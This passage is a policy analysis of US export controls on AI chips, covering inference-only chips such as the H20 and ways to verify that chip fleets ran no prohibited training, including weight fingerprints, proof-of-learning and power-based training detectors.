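Supporters of this approach argue that most foreign customers want to use a good model and have no plans to train one. If the United States sells them computing for inference, their hospitals and banks benefit, US companies earn the revenue, and the largest training runs stay where US officials can supervise them. Companies and trade groups made the commercial part of this argument earlier, in comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published with its second set of AI chip rules. They said that revenue from China paid for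 American research, that controls had already helped Chinese suppliers, and that foreign manufacturers would start designing products without US parts. BIS agreed that trade with China was important, but said it had become much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes.

A chip that runs models well but trains them poorly would avoid much of this difficulty, because nobody would have to monitor how the customer used it.

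### What each job needs from a chip

In ordinary pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, many chips each process part of a batch of data, then combine their results and update the weights before starting the next batch. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains that developers usually put the machines in one building because the machines exchange updates so often. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle much of the time.

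Text generation depends more on memory bandwidth. For every token, a chip does about two operations with each one-byte weight it reads. An H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. It takes about 295 simultaneous users to keep an H100's arithmetic units fully busy.

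This calculation leaves out the stored context of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for each user. It also doesn't apply to processing the user's prompt, which depends mostly on computing power because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once.

The table compares the chips at issue. The last column uses the same assumptions as before, 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

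| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Link speed to other chips | Memory bandwidth | 10,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1,980 trillion | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 293 days |
| H800 | 1,980 trillion | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 293 days, plus any delay from slower links |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 5.4 years |
| H200 | 1,980 trillion | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 293 days |

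### The H800 and the limit on link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first controls on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license to export a chip to China if it exceeded a computing threshold and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that this rate counted traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections, except those to memory. Nvidia could comply by reducing either computing power or link speed. It cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the H800.

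DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe how the company worked around the slower links:

- It gave each server eight fast network cards, one per chip, to improve connections between servers.
- It avoided splitting individual layers of the model across chips during training, which requires especially heavy traffic.
- V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 specialized subnetworks, or "experts". DeepSeek restricted those eight to at most four servers, so that a token crossed the slower network fewer times.
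- It scheduled the work so that chips could compute and communicate simultaneously, and sent some data in 8-bit form to halve its size.

These measures took up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units away from training to handle communication, though an H100 cluster would also have needed some for this. Training was still efficient. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours. By BIS's formula, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 54 days, or about 35% of the chips' 16-bit maximum. This percentage somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because it did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

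The number of chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the company to 2,048. With all 16,384 and no loss of efficiency, the run would have taken about a week. Developing the model also took more computing than the final run used. Allen told a congressional committee in *Written Testimony* that the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million left out the hundreds of experiments before that run.

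By October 2023, BIS had concluded that chips outside its 2022 control could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It replaced the old test with limits on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP relative to the size of the chip. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. In its replies to comments, BIS said it was keeping the link-speed test, but the new control paragraphs do not include it. Nvidia had sold the H800 for nearly seven months when the United States blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

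### The H20 and the missing limit on memory

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, with less computing power but kept the links between chips. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so it trains about 6.7 times more slowly. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which one of the 2023 limits began. BIS had not limited memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80, with faster access, according to Tom's Hardware.

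The H20 was therefore close to the chip that supporters of selling inference would want. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The simple calculation above shows when this should be true:

| Users served together | H20's speed at generating text, relative to an H100 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 37 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.44 |
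| 295 or more | 0.15 |

With few users, memory speed limits both chips, so the H20, which has faster memory, performs better. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise found that the H20's clearest advantage was in latency when serving small groups. With many users, the H20 runs out of computing power first, though long conversations shift the balance back toward it because each one adds data for the chip to read. The H20 is less suited to reading long documents, where computing power matters most.

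A buyer could also make up for slow training by ordering more chips. The Institute for Progress reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. Those chips have about as much computing power as 194,000 H100s. If a single company could have linked them all, they would have completed 10^26 operations in about 15 days. Training this way would have been expensive, because at roughly $12,300 per chip, enough H20s to match one H100 would cost about $82,000, not counting the additional electricity and buildings.

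The EAR also had an end-use control on chips going into Chinese supercomputers, which applied even to chips below the TPP limits. The Institute for Progress calculated that the three buyers would have needed about 500 separate data centers to stay within it. The institute also argued that Tencent had probably already broken the rule by training Hunyuan-Large on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) examined Tencent's published training script, which was set up for servers with eight chips each and fast links between servers. This suggests that Tencent used a data center, but it doesn't establish which chips were inside or how many.

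The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license to ship H20s, then said three months later that it would grant licenses, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The Institute for Progress had proposed making memory bandwidth a control parameter, and BIS included it in the January 2026 terms for H200 sales. But the H200 has the H100's full computing power and faster memory, and the Institute for Security and Technology considers it well suited to both large-scale training and inference. Selling it to China meant no longer relying on the choice of chip to allow inference while restricting training.

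### The fixed-set proposal

Nvidia slowed the H800's links to all other chips. In January 2024, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed a "fixed set" design, which would keep a chip's links fast within a small group and make them very slow outside it. Their paper's subtitle, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes technical solutions for exempting chips from BIS's main AI chip controls. A manufacturer might be able to sell a powerful chip more freely if the chip could not join a large cluster.

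*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), co-authored by Kulp, describes a design in which the manufacturer assembles chips into a "pod" and authorizes each one to communicate at high speed only with the others. A protected hardware component verifies the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect unauthorized changes. In a more flexible version, chips check each other's cryptographic identities, and a regulator can raise or lower the number that may connect.

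*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a pod of 128 chips as an example. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would take about 63 years to reach 10^26 operations. Eight H200s can hold Kimi K2, so a pod of 128 could run a useful chatbot service. The paper estimates that building the limit into chips would take three to five years. It estimates one to two years for enforcing the limit with network equipment, using inspections and cameras to confirm that nobody had added cables.

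The pod would have to be large enough for efficient inference, and the size required changes over time. DeepSeek generates text with its V3 and R1 models on groups of 144 H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), already more than the example allows. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* describes Google systems that can put over 1,000 chips in one fast group for serving large models. Faster links also speed up answers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a model like V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for a user over their network, but about 1,200 over the much faster links in a newer Nvidia system. These are theoretical maximums, but they show that a strict link limit would also slow inference.

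Operators also have to replace failed chips, so they would need a secure way to admit the replacements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect supposedly separate pods. The owner would then not need to break into every chip.

Manufacturers already sell some chips specifically for inference, but these chips aren't always bad at training. SemiAnalysis found that Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia2 were nearly the same chip, except that the training version had four link ports and the inference version had two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that buyers could repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort. A chip that was unsuitable for training would need a deliberately restrictive design.

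### Inference inside training

These designs assume that training and inference are separate jobs, but reinforcement learning combines them. Developers now use it heavily to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts "a critical bottleneck".

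Post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, used to take a small share of the computing used to train a model. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. A year later, DeepSeek said that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pretraining cost. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining.

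Within reinforcement learning, the split between generating and updating depends on how one measures it. By BIS's formula, training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it (6 per weight against 2), so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. But chips generate text inefficiently because they wait for memory. Suppose they achieve 10% utilization when generating and 40% when training:

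generation's share of chip time = (2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.1 + 6 ÷ 0.4) = 57%

If the developer discards half the attempts before training, inference's share of the fleet's time rises to 73%. The utilization figures are illustrative, but under these assumptions inference takes more than half of the fleet's time in a "training" stage.

A developer could use H20s to generate text for training and keep its better chips for updating the weights. The two groups would not need especially fast links, because the H20s would send back text, which takes up little space, and receive new weights from time to time, with each transfer taking minutes. A customer could accurately tell a data center that its H20s were only running a model.

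Synthetic data raises the same problem in pretraining. A model with 37 billion active weights can generate a trillion tokens with about 7.4 × 10^22 operations, around 2% of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. The developer can then train another model on the text elsewhere. A ban on using exported chips "for training" covers this only if it includes producing the data. BIS's 2025 control on weights sometimes counted the operations used to generate data, but a chip cannot distinguish generating training data from other inference.

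Inference chips are still not a full substitute for training chips, because reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model that somebody has to produce. A company with only H20s could download an open model and improve it, but its results would depend partly on how good that model was.

### Training over slow links

Link limits also depend on the assumption that chips have to exchange updates after every batch. In a method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips, or "islands", each train their own copy of the model for many steps and only then combine their changes. Consider a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, trained in steps of 10 seconds:

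| Traffic into or out of a 128-chip pod | Approximate data rate |
| --- | --- |
| Exchanging updates at every step | 20 GB/s |
| Exchanging them every 100 steps | 200 MB/s |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 50 MB/s |
| Reading users' text prompts at DeepSeek's H800 speeds | 5 MB/s |

The last row assumes that each chip processes 9,213 tokens per second, DeepSeek's upper figure for reading prompts on H800s, and that each token takes four bytes. DiLoCo reduces the gap between training and text inference from a factor of about 4,000 to a factor of 10. A regulator could still set a limit between the two, but with much less room for error. Such a limit might also block services that handle images or video, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges.

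How well this kind of training works depends on the connection. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested eight workers training a small model over links of 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home internet connection. When the workers exchanged updates every 100 steps, they spent 36% of the time computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised that to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Data centers usually have far better connections. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights in separate locations and found that the exchanges could fit entirely within the time the chips spent computing.

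That model is still small. Training it at 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, would take about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, nearly 6,000 times fewer than 10^26. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* says the overhead is unknown at frontier scale, although its simulations found a significant effect only with many islands, little memory and little bandwidth. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that these methods could undermine limits on cluster size, and evaluates countermeasures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicted that fixed sets would offer modest benefits, which might shrink quickly as the methods improved.

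Large developers had reasons to spread training across sites before DiLoCo. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*. Researchers are also working on running training and inference on the same machines. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) describes how to schedule the exchanges in distributed training so that they don't disrupt a service running on the same infrastructure. If that becomes common, regulators will learn little about what else runs at a site from its license as an "inference data center."

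### When inference is the capability

Besides using inference to build a better model, a buyer can get more from the model it already has by running it longer or running more copies. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 use additional computing to work through a problem before answering, and developers can run many copies of a model as agents on different parts of a task.

At eight chips per copy, 10,000 H200s could run 1,250 copies of Kimi K2. If each copy served 30 agents at once, that would be 37,500 agents working around the clock. At 16 chips per copy, the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered could run about 2.4 million agents. The figure of 30 agents per copy is a guess, and thousands of mediocre agents may accomplish less than a few good ones. But for work that can be divided up, such as searching software for security flaws, the number of agents could matter a great deal.

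This is a serious problem for the strategy if the main worry is cyberattacks or military planning, because a rule that allowed unlimited inference would also allow these uses unless it barred the user. It is less serious if the main worry is who builds the most capable model. The United States could then tolerate large foreign fleets of chips running models a generation behind, as long as those chips didn't help their owners catch up.

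### Slowing training without stopping it

Supporters can accept most of these difficulties and still argue that making training slower is worthwhile. If the largest training runs quadruple in size each year, the rate assumed earlier, a handicap in speed can be converted into a delay:

delay in months = 12 × log(slowdown) ÷ log(4)

For the H20's factor of 6.7, the delay is about 16 months. A 15% loss of computing power to slow links, roughly the share of processing units that DeepSeek used for communication, would cause a delay of only about a month and a half. By this measure, limiting computing power delays a buyer far more than limiting links did in the H800's case. The calculation assumes that the buyer has as many chips as its rivals and improves its methods no faster.

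Some evidence suggests that chip controls caused real difficulty. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money. CNAS (2023), a US think tank, argued that the gap would grow under a fixed limit because chips sold elsewhere would keep improving. That argument assumes a fixed limit, but BIS has since allowed H200 sales. It also assumes that Chinese manufacturers cannot fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia's links were over ten times as fast as the standard connection on Huawei's 910C. Huawei has since developed its own faster system.

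A delay of 16 months could give developers time to build safeguards and governments time to prepare, as BIS hoped in 2025. The delay would help less if a model 16 months behind the frontier could already cause the harm in question.

Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. The most useful would be current figures from several frontier developers on how they divide chip time among pretraining, updating weights in reinforcement learning, and generating text for training. If generation took only a tenth, selling inference chips would help buyers little with training. If it took more than half, the case for treating inference chips as harmless would be very weak. For fixed sets of chips, the decisive test would be a training run of at least 10^25 operations over links slow enough to satisfy the proposed limit, with losses in speed and quality measured against an ordinary run. If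 the losses were only a few percent, link limits would no longer be worth building into chips.

It would also help to know how Chinese companies used the roughly one million H20s that the Institute for Progress estimated they had in early 2025. If nearly all of those chips ran models for customers, the slower chip did much of what supporters hoped, even though it could have trained models. The companies' job records could show how the chips were used, but outsiders would need a way to check that the records were complete.

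## Proving that a fleet of chips ran no prohibited training

An inspector can show that a company trained a large model with only one good piece of evidence, such as the finished weights, but showing that it didn't requires evidence about every chip the company had and all the time those chips were running. The inspector therefore needs a complete list of chips, an account of their working hours, and a reliable way to check that each job in the account was what the company said it was.

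Even a small gap in an operator's account of its chip time can matter. A fleet of 50,000 H200s has 438 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total, and a run of 10^25 takes 1.6%. An operator that can explain 98% of its fleet's time therefore still has enough unexplained time for a run three times the size of Kimi K2's. Those hours would be of little use for training unless they fell on linked chips at about the same time, so an inspector should check when and on which chips the gaps occur, as well as how large they are.

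### What a meter can rule out

The simplest meter would count the operations each chip performs. A fleet whose counters add up to 10^26 may have trained one model with all of those operations, trained a thousand models with 10^23 operations each, or only run inference. Any large, busy fleet will eventually pass 10^26, whatever its chips are doing.

A low reading is more informative than a high one. If trustworthy counters show that a fleet has done fewer than 10^26 operations since installation, it can't have completed a run of that size, and nobody has to examine its customers' jobs to establish this. The fleet could still have contributed to a larger run that continued elsewhere.

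An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own counters could measure electricity instead, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tightly electricity use limits the amount of computation a chip could have done. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, it varied by a factor of two depending on the values being multiplied.

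An inspector who knew the format of the declared work could still be unable to rule out extra work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the extra work might use a faster format. This is a theoretical worst case, but the researchers also measured pairs of runs that used the same energy even though one did extra work equal to up to 41% of capacity.

Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would cut the worst case for undeclared work to 34% of the chip's theoretical maximum, but only if the inspector also knew the chip's clock speed, which a power meter doesn't show. Further assumptions, mainly that any undeclared work resembles the language-model calculations the researchers measured, lower it to 5.9%. For 50,000 H200s, that is about 9 × 10^25 operations a year. This figure is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues did not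 extend their result from one chip to a whole data center. It suggests that energy accounting alone is too imprecise to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations on a fleet that large, though it could be enough for a fleet a tenth the size.

### Shavit's proposal

A total amount of computing can't be divided into separate training runs without some record of what the chips were working on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get that record, with measures for the chip, the data center and the supply chain.

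The chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) briefly interrupts work at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example. It copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short number that works as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same one. The inspector reads only the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights.

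The developer keeps a training transcript in the data center, which records the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights saved during training. When an inspector finds a fingerprint of some weights on a chip, the owner must produce the transcript of the run that led to them. The inspector checks that the transcript is genuine and uses it to work out the size of the run. A fingerprint alone doesn't show how large a run was, so every run that left one on an inspected chip needs a transcript, even a student's small experiment. The record-keeping requirement therefore applies to many more people than the limit on training does.

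In the supply chain, governments keep a directory of who owns each chip. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make sufficiently advanced chips, so the directory could start at those factories and follow each chip to its owner. US export licenses already record some of this information, and the AI Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly chip reports would have added more.

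The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the directory, reads the fingerprints and looks for physical signs of tampering. The operator could also send the server to a neutral site for inspection. This might suit governments that object to foreign inspectors in their data centers, as India objected in 1986 to inspectors at its weather computer.

The system has a built-in delay. A fingerprint from the first 10^26 operations of a run doesn't show a breach of a 10^26 limit, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run of at least twice the threshold, and suggests that regulators halve the detection threshold if they want to catch smaller violations. In the basic version, inspectors find the run within a month after it ends, but by then someone may have copied the weights. Regulators could catch it earlier by using a still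 lower threshold and inspecting continuously.

It is also unclear how the firmware would recognize weights. AI chips do other work, such as climate modeling, and different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from fingerprinting, and the system could then show only that the remaining chips had complied.

### How many chips to inspect

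Inspectors don't need to check every chip, because finding one that took part is enough. If a share q of the fleet took part and inspectors choose n chips at random, the chance that they miss every participating chip is (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − q)

If 10% of the chips took part, this gives 28.4, so inspectors need 29 checks. If 760 of 50,000 took part, inspectors need about 200 checks. The table compares several cases for a fleet of 50,000 H200s.

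| Chips that took part | Share of the fleet | Time they would need for 10^26 operations | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33,000 | 66% | 3 months | 3 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 10 months | 14 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1.6 years | 29 |
| 760 | 1.5% | 10.6 years | 196 |

The runs that are hardest to find are also the slowest. A few dozen inspections a year could be enough to enforce a limit near the frontier, but a limit on much smaller runs would be very expensive to enforce. Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take about 60 inspections a year, while the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23 operations) would take 24,300.

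If inspectors find nothing, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only participation by more than roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, as a share of the fleet. After 200 clean checks, they can rule out participation by more than about 1.5% of the fleet. To rule out a group of 100 chips among 50,000, they would need about 1,500 clean checks.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The list includes every chip, and the inspectors rather than the operator draw the sample.
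- The operator can't replace a chip or alter its log after learning which chips the inspectors chose.
- Every chip that took part holds a fingerprint from the run, and inspectors always recognize it.
- The whole run took place on this fleet.

Shavit's full formula allows for chips that log no fingerprint during a run. If a chip logs f fingerprints a day on average and works on a run for t days, the chance that it logs at least one is 1 − e^(−ft). At one fingerprint every ten days, that chance is 95% for a chip that works on the run for a month, but only 50% for a week. The 29 checks therefore become about 30 if chips work on the run for a month, or 58 if they work on it for a week, and the 196 become 206 or about 390. More frequent fingerprints would reduce these numbers but interrupt training more often.

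The assumption of a single fleet fails if several owners contribute chips to the same run, since each owner's share may be small. Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they were one fleet. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations among ten million chips, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Ten million chips may now be too low an estimate, because exporters sought licenses for 3.4 million chips for China alone in the six months to May 2026. The number of inspectors also looks manageable only if governments agree to the inspections.

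### Checking a training transcript

The inspector uses a fingerprint to find a transcript, and must then check whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a method that takes less, called proof-of-learning, for developers who wanted to prove that they had trained a model. The verifier picks two consecutive saved copies of the weights, repeats only the training between them, and checks whether the result matches the later copy.

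A repeated training run will not match the original exactly, even if the developer described the original honestly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A training run involves a huge number of additions, and thousands of chips don't always do them in the same order, so the results of the two runs gradually diverge.

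The verifier therefore accepts a small difference:

error = distance between the repeated and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved during the segment

The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary hardware noise but narrow enough for the verifier to detect a different training run. The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's, which may be hard to get if the developer uses its own chip design.

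*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added tests that take less computation and that a verifier can apply to every segment. One test relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting data it has just trained on. If the transcript lists certain passages in the tenth segment, the model's predictions of those passages should improve noticeably at the end of that segment. Testing 1% of the passages was enough to see the effect.

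In another test, the developer computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate both the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single character would change the entire order, so the developer can't choose a convincing dataset after the run. Without this protection, more than one transcript might seem to lead to the same weights.

These tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run. For a run of 10^26 operations, that would occupy 1,000 H200s for about 38 days. If a transcript has 1,000 equal segments and a tenth of them are false, repeating 29 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding a false one and takes another 2.9% of the original computing. If only one segment is false, a random sample will probably miss it, so verifiers also look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.

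Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a model with 124 million weights and about 8.8 billion tokens. By BIS's formula, that is 6.5 × 10^18 operations, or 15 million times fewer than 10^26. They also found the memorization effect in models with up to a billion weights, where it was clearer. The results give no evidence that the method fails at a larger scale, but frontier training also involves different hardware and more complicated procedures.

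The tests don't detect small amounts of unreported data. This would matter for a rule against training on weapons research, for example, but much less for a limit on the size of a training run, because a little extra data adds few operations. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training for some models, presents a more serious problem. The developer can't fix the order of the data in advance, because the model generates much of it during training. A verifier could still repeat segments of such a run, but would have less assurance that the transcript was the only one that fit the weights.

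### Re-running declared inference

Many data centers spend most of their time on inference, so an inspector also has to check an operator's claim that its chips were running inference. The operator can record the model, prompts and answers, and the inspector can rerun a random sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this partial workload re-execution and combines it with constraints that rule out false declarations, such as the requirement that any model used for large-scale inference have a declared training history. A company running Kimi K2 could instead show that its weights match the published ones, although that wouldn't reveal how Moonshot trained them.

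Rounding also complicates checks on inference, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. According to *DiFR* (2025), that order often depends on how many requests the server is handling. Engineers can remove much of this variation with specially written programs, and the inspector can then demand an identical answer from the same model, software and type of chip. But operators often use several types of chip and their own software, so *DiFR* predicts that inspectors will still need statistical tests that allow for harmless differences.

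Re-running the work to confirm the answers does not account for all of the chips' time. Suppose an operator says that 10,000 H200s spent a month answering questions at 10% utilization, which is plausible for generating text. If better software could have reached 15%, about 6,700 chips could have done the same work, leaving 3,300 for something else. The inspector would need to know how fast the operator's system really ran, perhaps by timing it under a similar load. Re-running the work also wouldn't show whether the customer used the answers to train another model.

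### Recognizing training from power and counters

Transcripts and re-runs require a lot of cooperation from the developer. Inspectors could choose which machines to examine by using a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to detect training from measurements of a chip's power use and activity. These measurements differ between training and inference because training does more computation per token and regularly pauses to update the weights.

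*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic in and out of the chip, to distinguish training from other work. The data covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips in a server. The classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the measurements of other work as training. A version trained without data from a particular chip model still recognized other work on that model at least 99.4% of the time. Taking the readings once a second didn't slow the chips, whereas a more detailed profiling tool used in another study increased running times by at least 1,200%.

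An inspector may not be able to trust readings reported by the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't seen. The weight update was especially easy to recognize because the chip briefly draws less power. To use such a probe, an inspector would need physical access to the server and probably a continuing presence at the site.

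Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured current, but the monitor learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. On one H200 running a model with 168 million weights, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of which was idle time.

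*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a large training run can be detected from the power use of a whole building. The chips in such a run compute together and then exchange updates, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which is much faster than an ordinary billing meter. The tests used simulated data in which the large run drew 90% of the site's AI power, so they give little evidence about whether the method would detect a run that uses a tenth of a busy data center.

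| Experiment | What it measured | Scale | Detection | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in chip readings | 9 chip models, up to 8 chips per server | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current at the chip | One H200, 17 language models | 97% accuracy | 3% errors of all kinds |
| Kimpson | Current at the chip | One H200, one small model | 188 of 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
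| Kimpson and colleagues | Power for a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% of runs | 1% of five-minute recordings |

None of these experiments monitored a real cluster of thousands of chips. In such a cluster, traffic between servers might be the best additional evidence, because ordinary training moves far more data between machines than answering text questions does. Rahman and Tajdari found that training across several chips was easier to recognize than training on one, partly because of its communication patterns. When an operator deliberately disguises training, their classifier's accuracy can fall sharply, to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases it had not seen before.

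An alarm also doesn't prove that someone trained a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, because it only checked whether the work matched the declaration. The site-level method tests for a regular rhythm, which other programs and even some kinds of inference can produce. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

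A lack of alarms can also be misleading. In one test, Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings that defined normal activity for the monitor, but included them in the recordings that set the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms during declared work. Inspectors can detect this fault by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Inspectors should also supervise the original recordings and make them on several days, because a monitor that used a reference from one session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

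### Why accurate classifiers produce mostly false alarms

Because prohibited training is probably rare, an accuracy of 98% may not be high enough to act on. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates for short recordings applied to whole jobs, their classifier would flag 99 of the 100 training jobs and about 3,060 of the other 99,900. Only 3% of the flagged jobs would be training, and most of those training jobs would probably be small and legal.

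Continuous monitoring would produce even more false alarms. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 a day. Kimpson's recordings are too short to support a precise rate, and a single alarm could easily have been bad luck, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave 136 false alarms a day.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by combining signals before they investigate. A 10^26-operation run needs thousands of chips working together for months, so inspectors can ignore a five-second alarm on one chip and look for large groups that appear to train for weeks. Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole sites and combined the five-minute results over a day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. If real sites behaved like the simulation, a regulator monitoring 1,000 sites would investigate one or two false alarms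 a day. Combining results helps less when errors repeat. If a customer's program resembles training, the classifier will probably misclassify it every day, and the inspector will need some other way to clear that customer.

### Installed chips and new ones

Chips already in data centers can provide much of this evidence, although the operator controls some of it. New chips or firmware would mainly make the records harder to alter.

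| Evidence | With installed chips | With new chips or firmware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which chips exist | Sales and license records, serial numbers, site visits | Serial numbers that nobody can change |
| How much they worked | Built-in readings, job records, external power meters | Counters that the operator's software can't alter |
| What kind of work they did | Classifiers, current probes, re-run inference | Fingerprints of weights at random times |
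| How a model was trained | Transcripts and repeated segments | Fingerprints that link a transcript to particular chips |

A regulator could begin by requiring operators to keep a chip inventory and job records, and developers to keep transcripts of large runs. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of servers and compare the records with power readings. They might find careless or openly prohibited training, but they would be much less likely to catch an operator willing to falsify its records. Stronger assurance depends on signed reports from the hardware and on letting inspectors check data and weights without exposing either.

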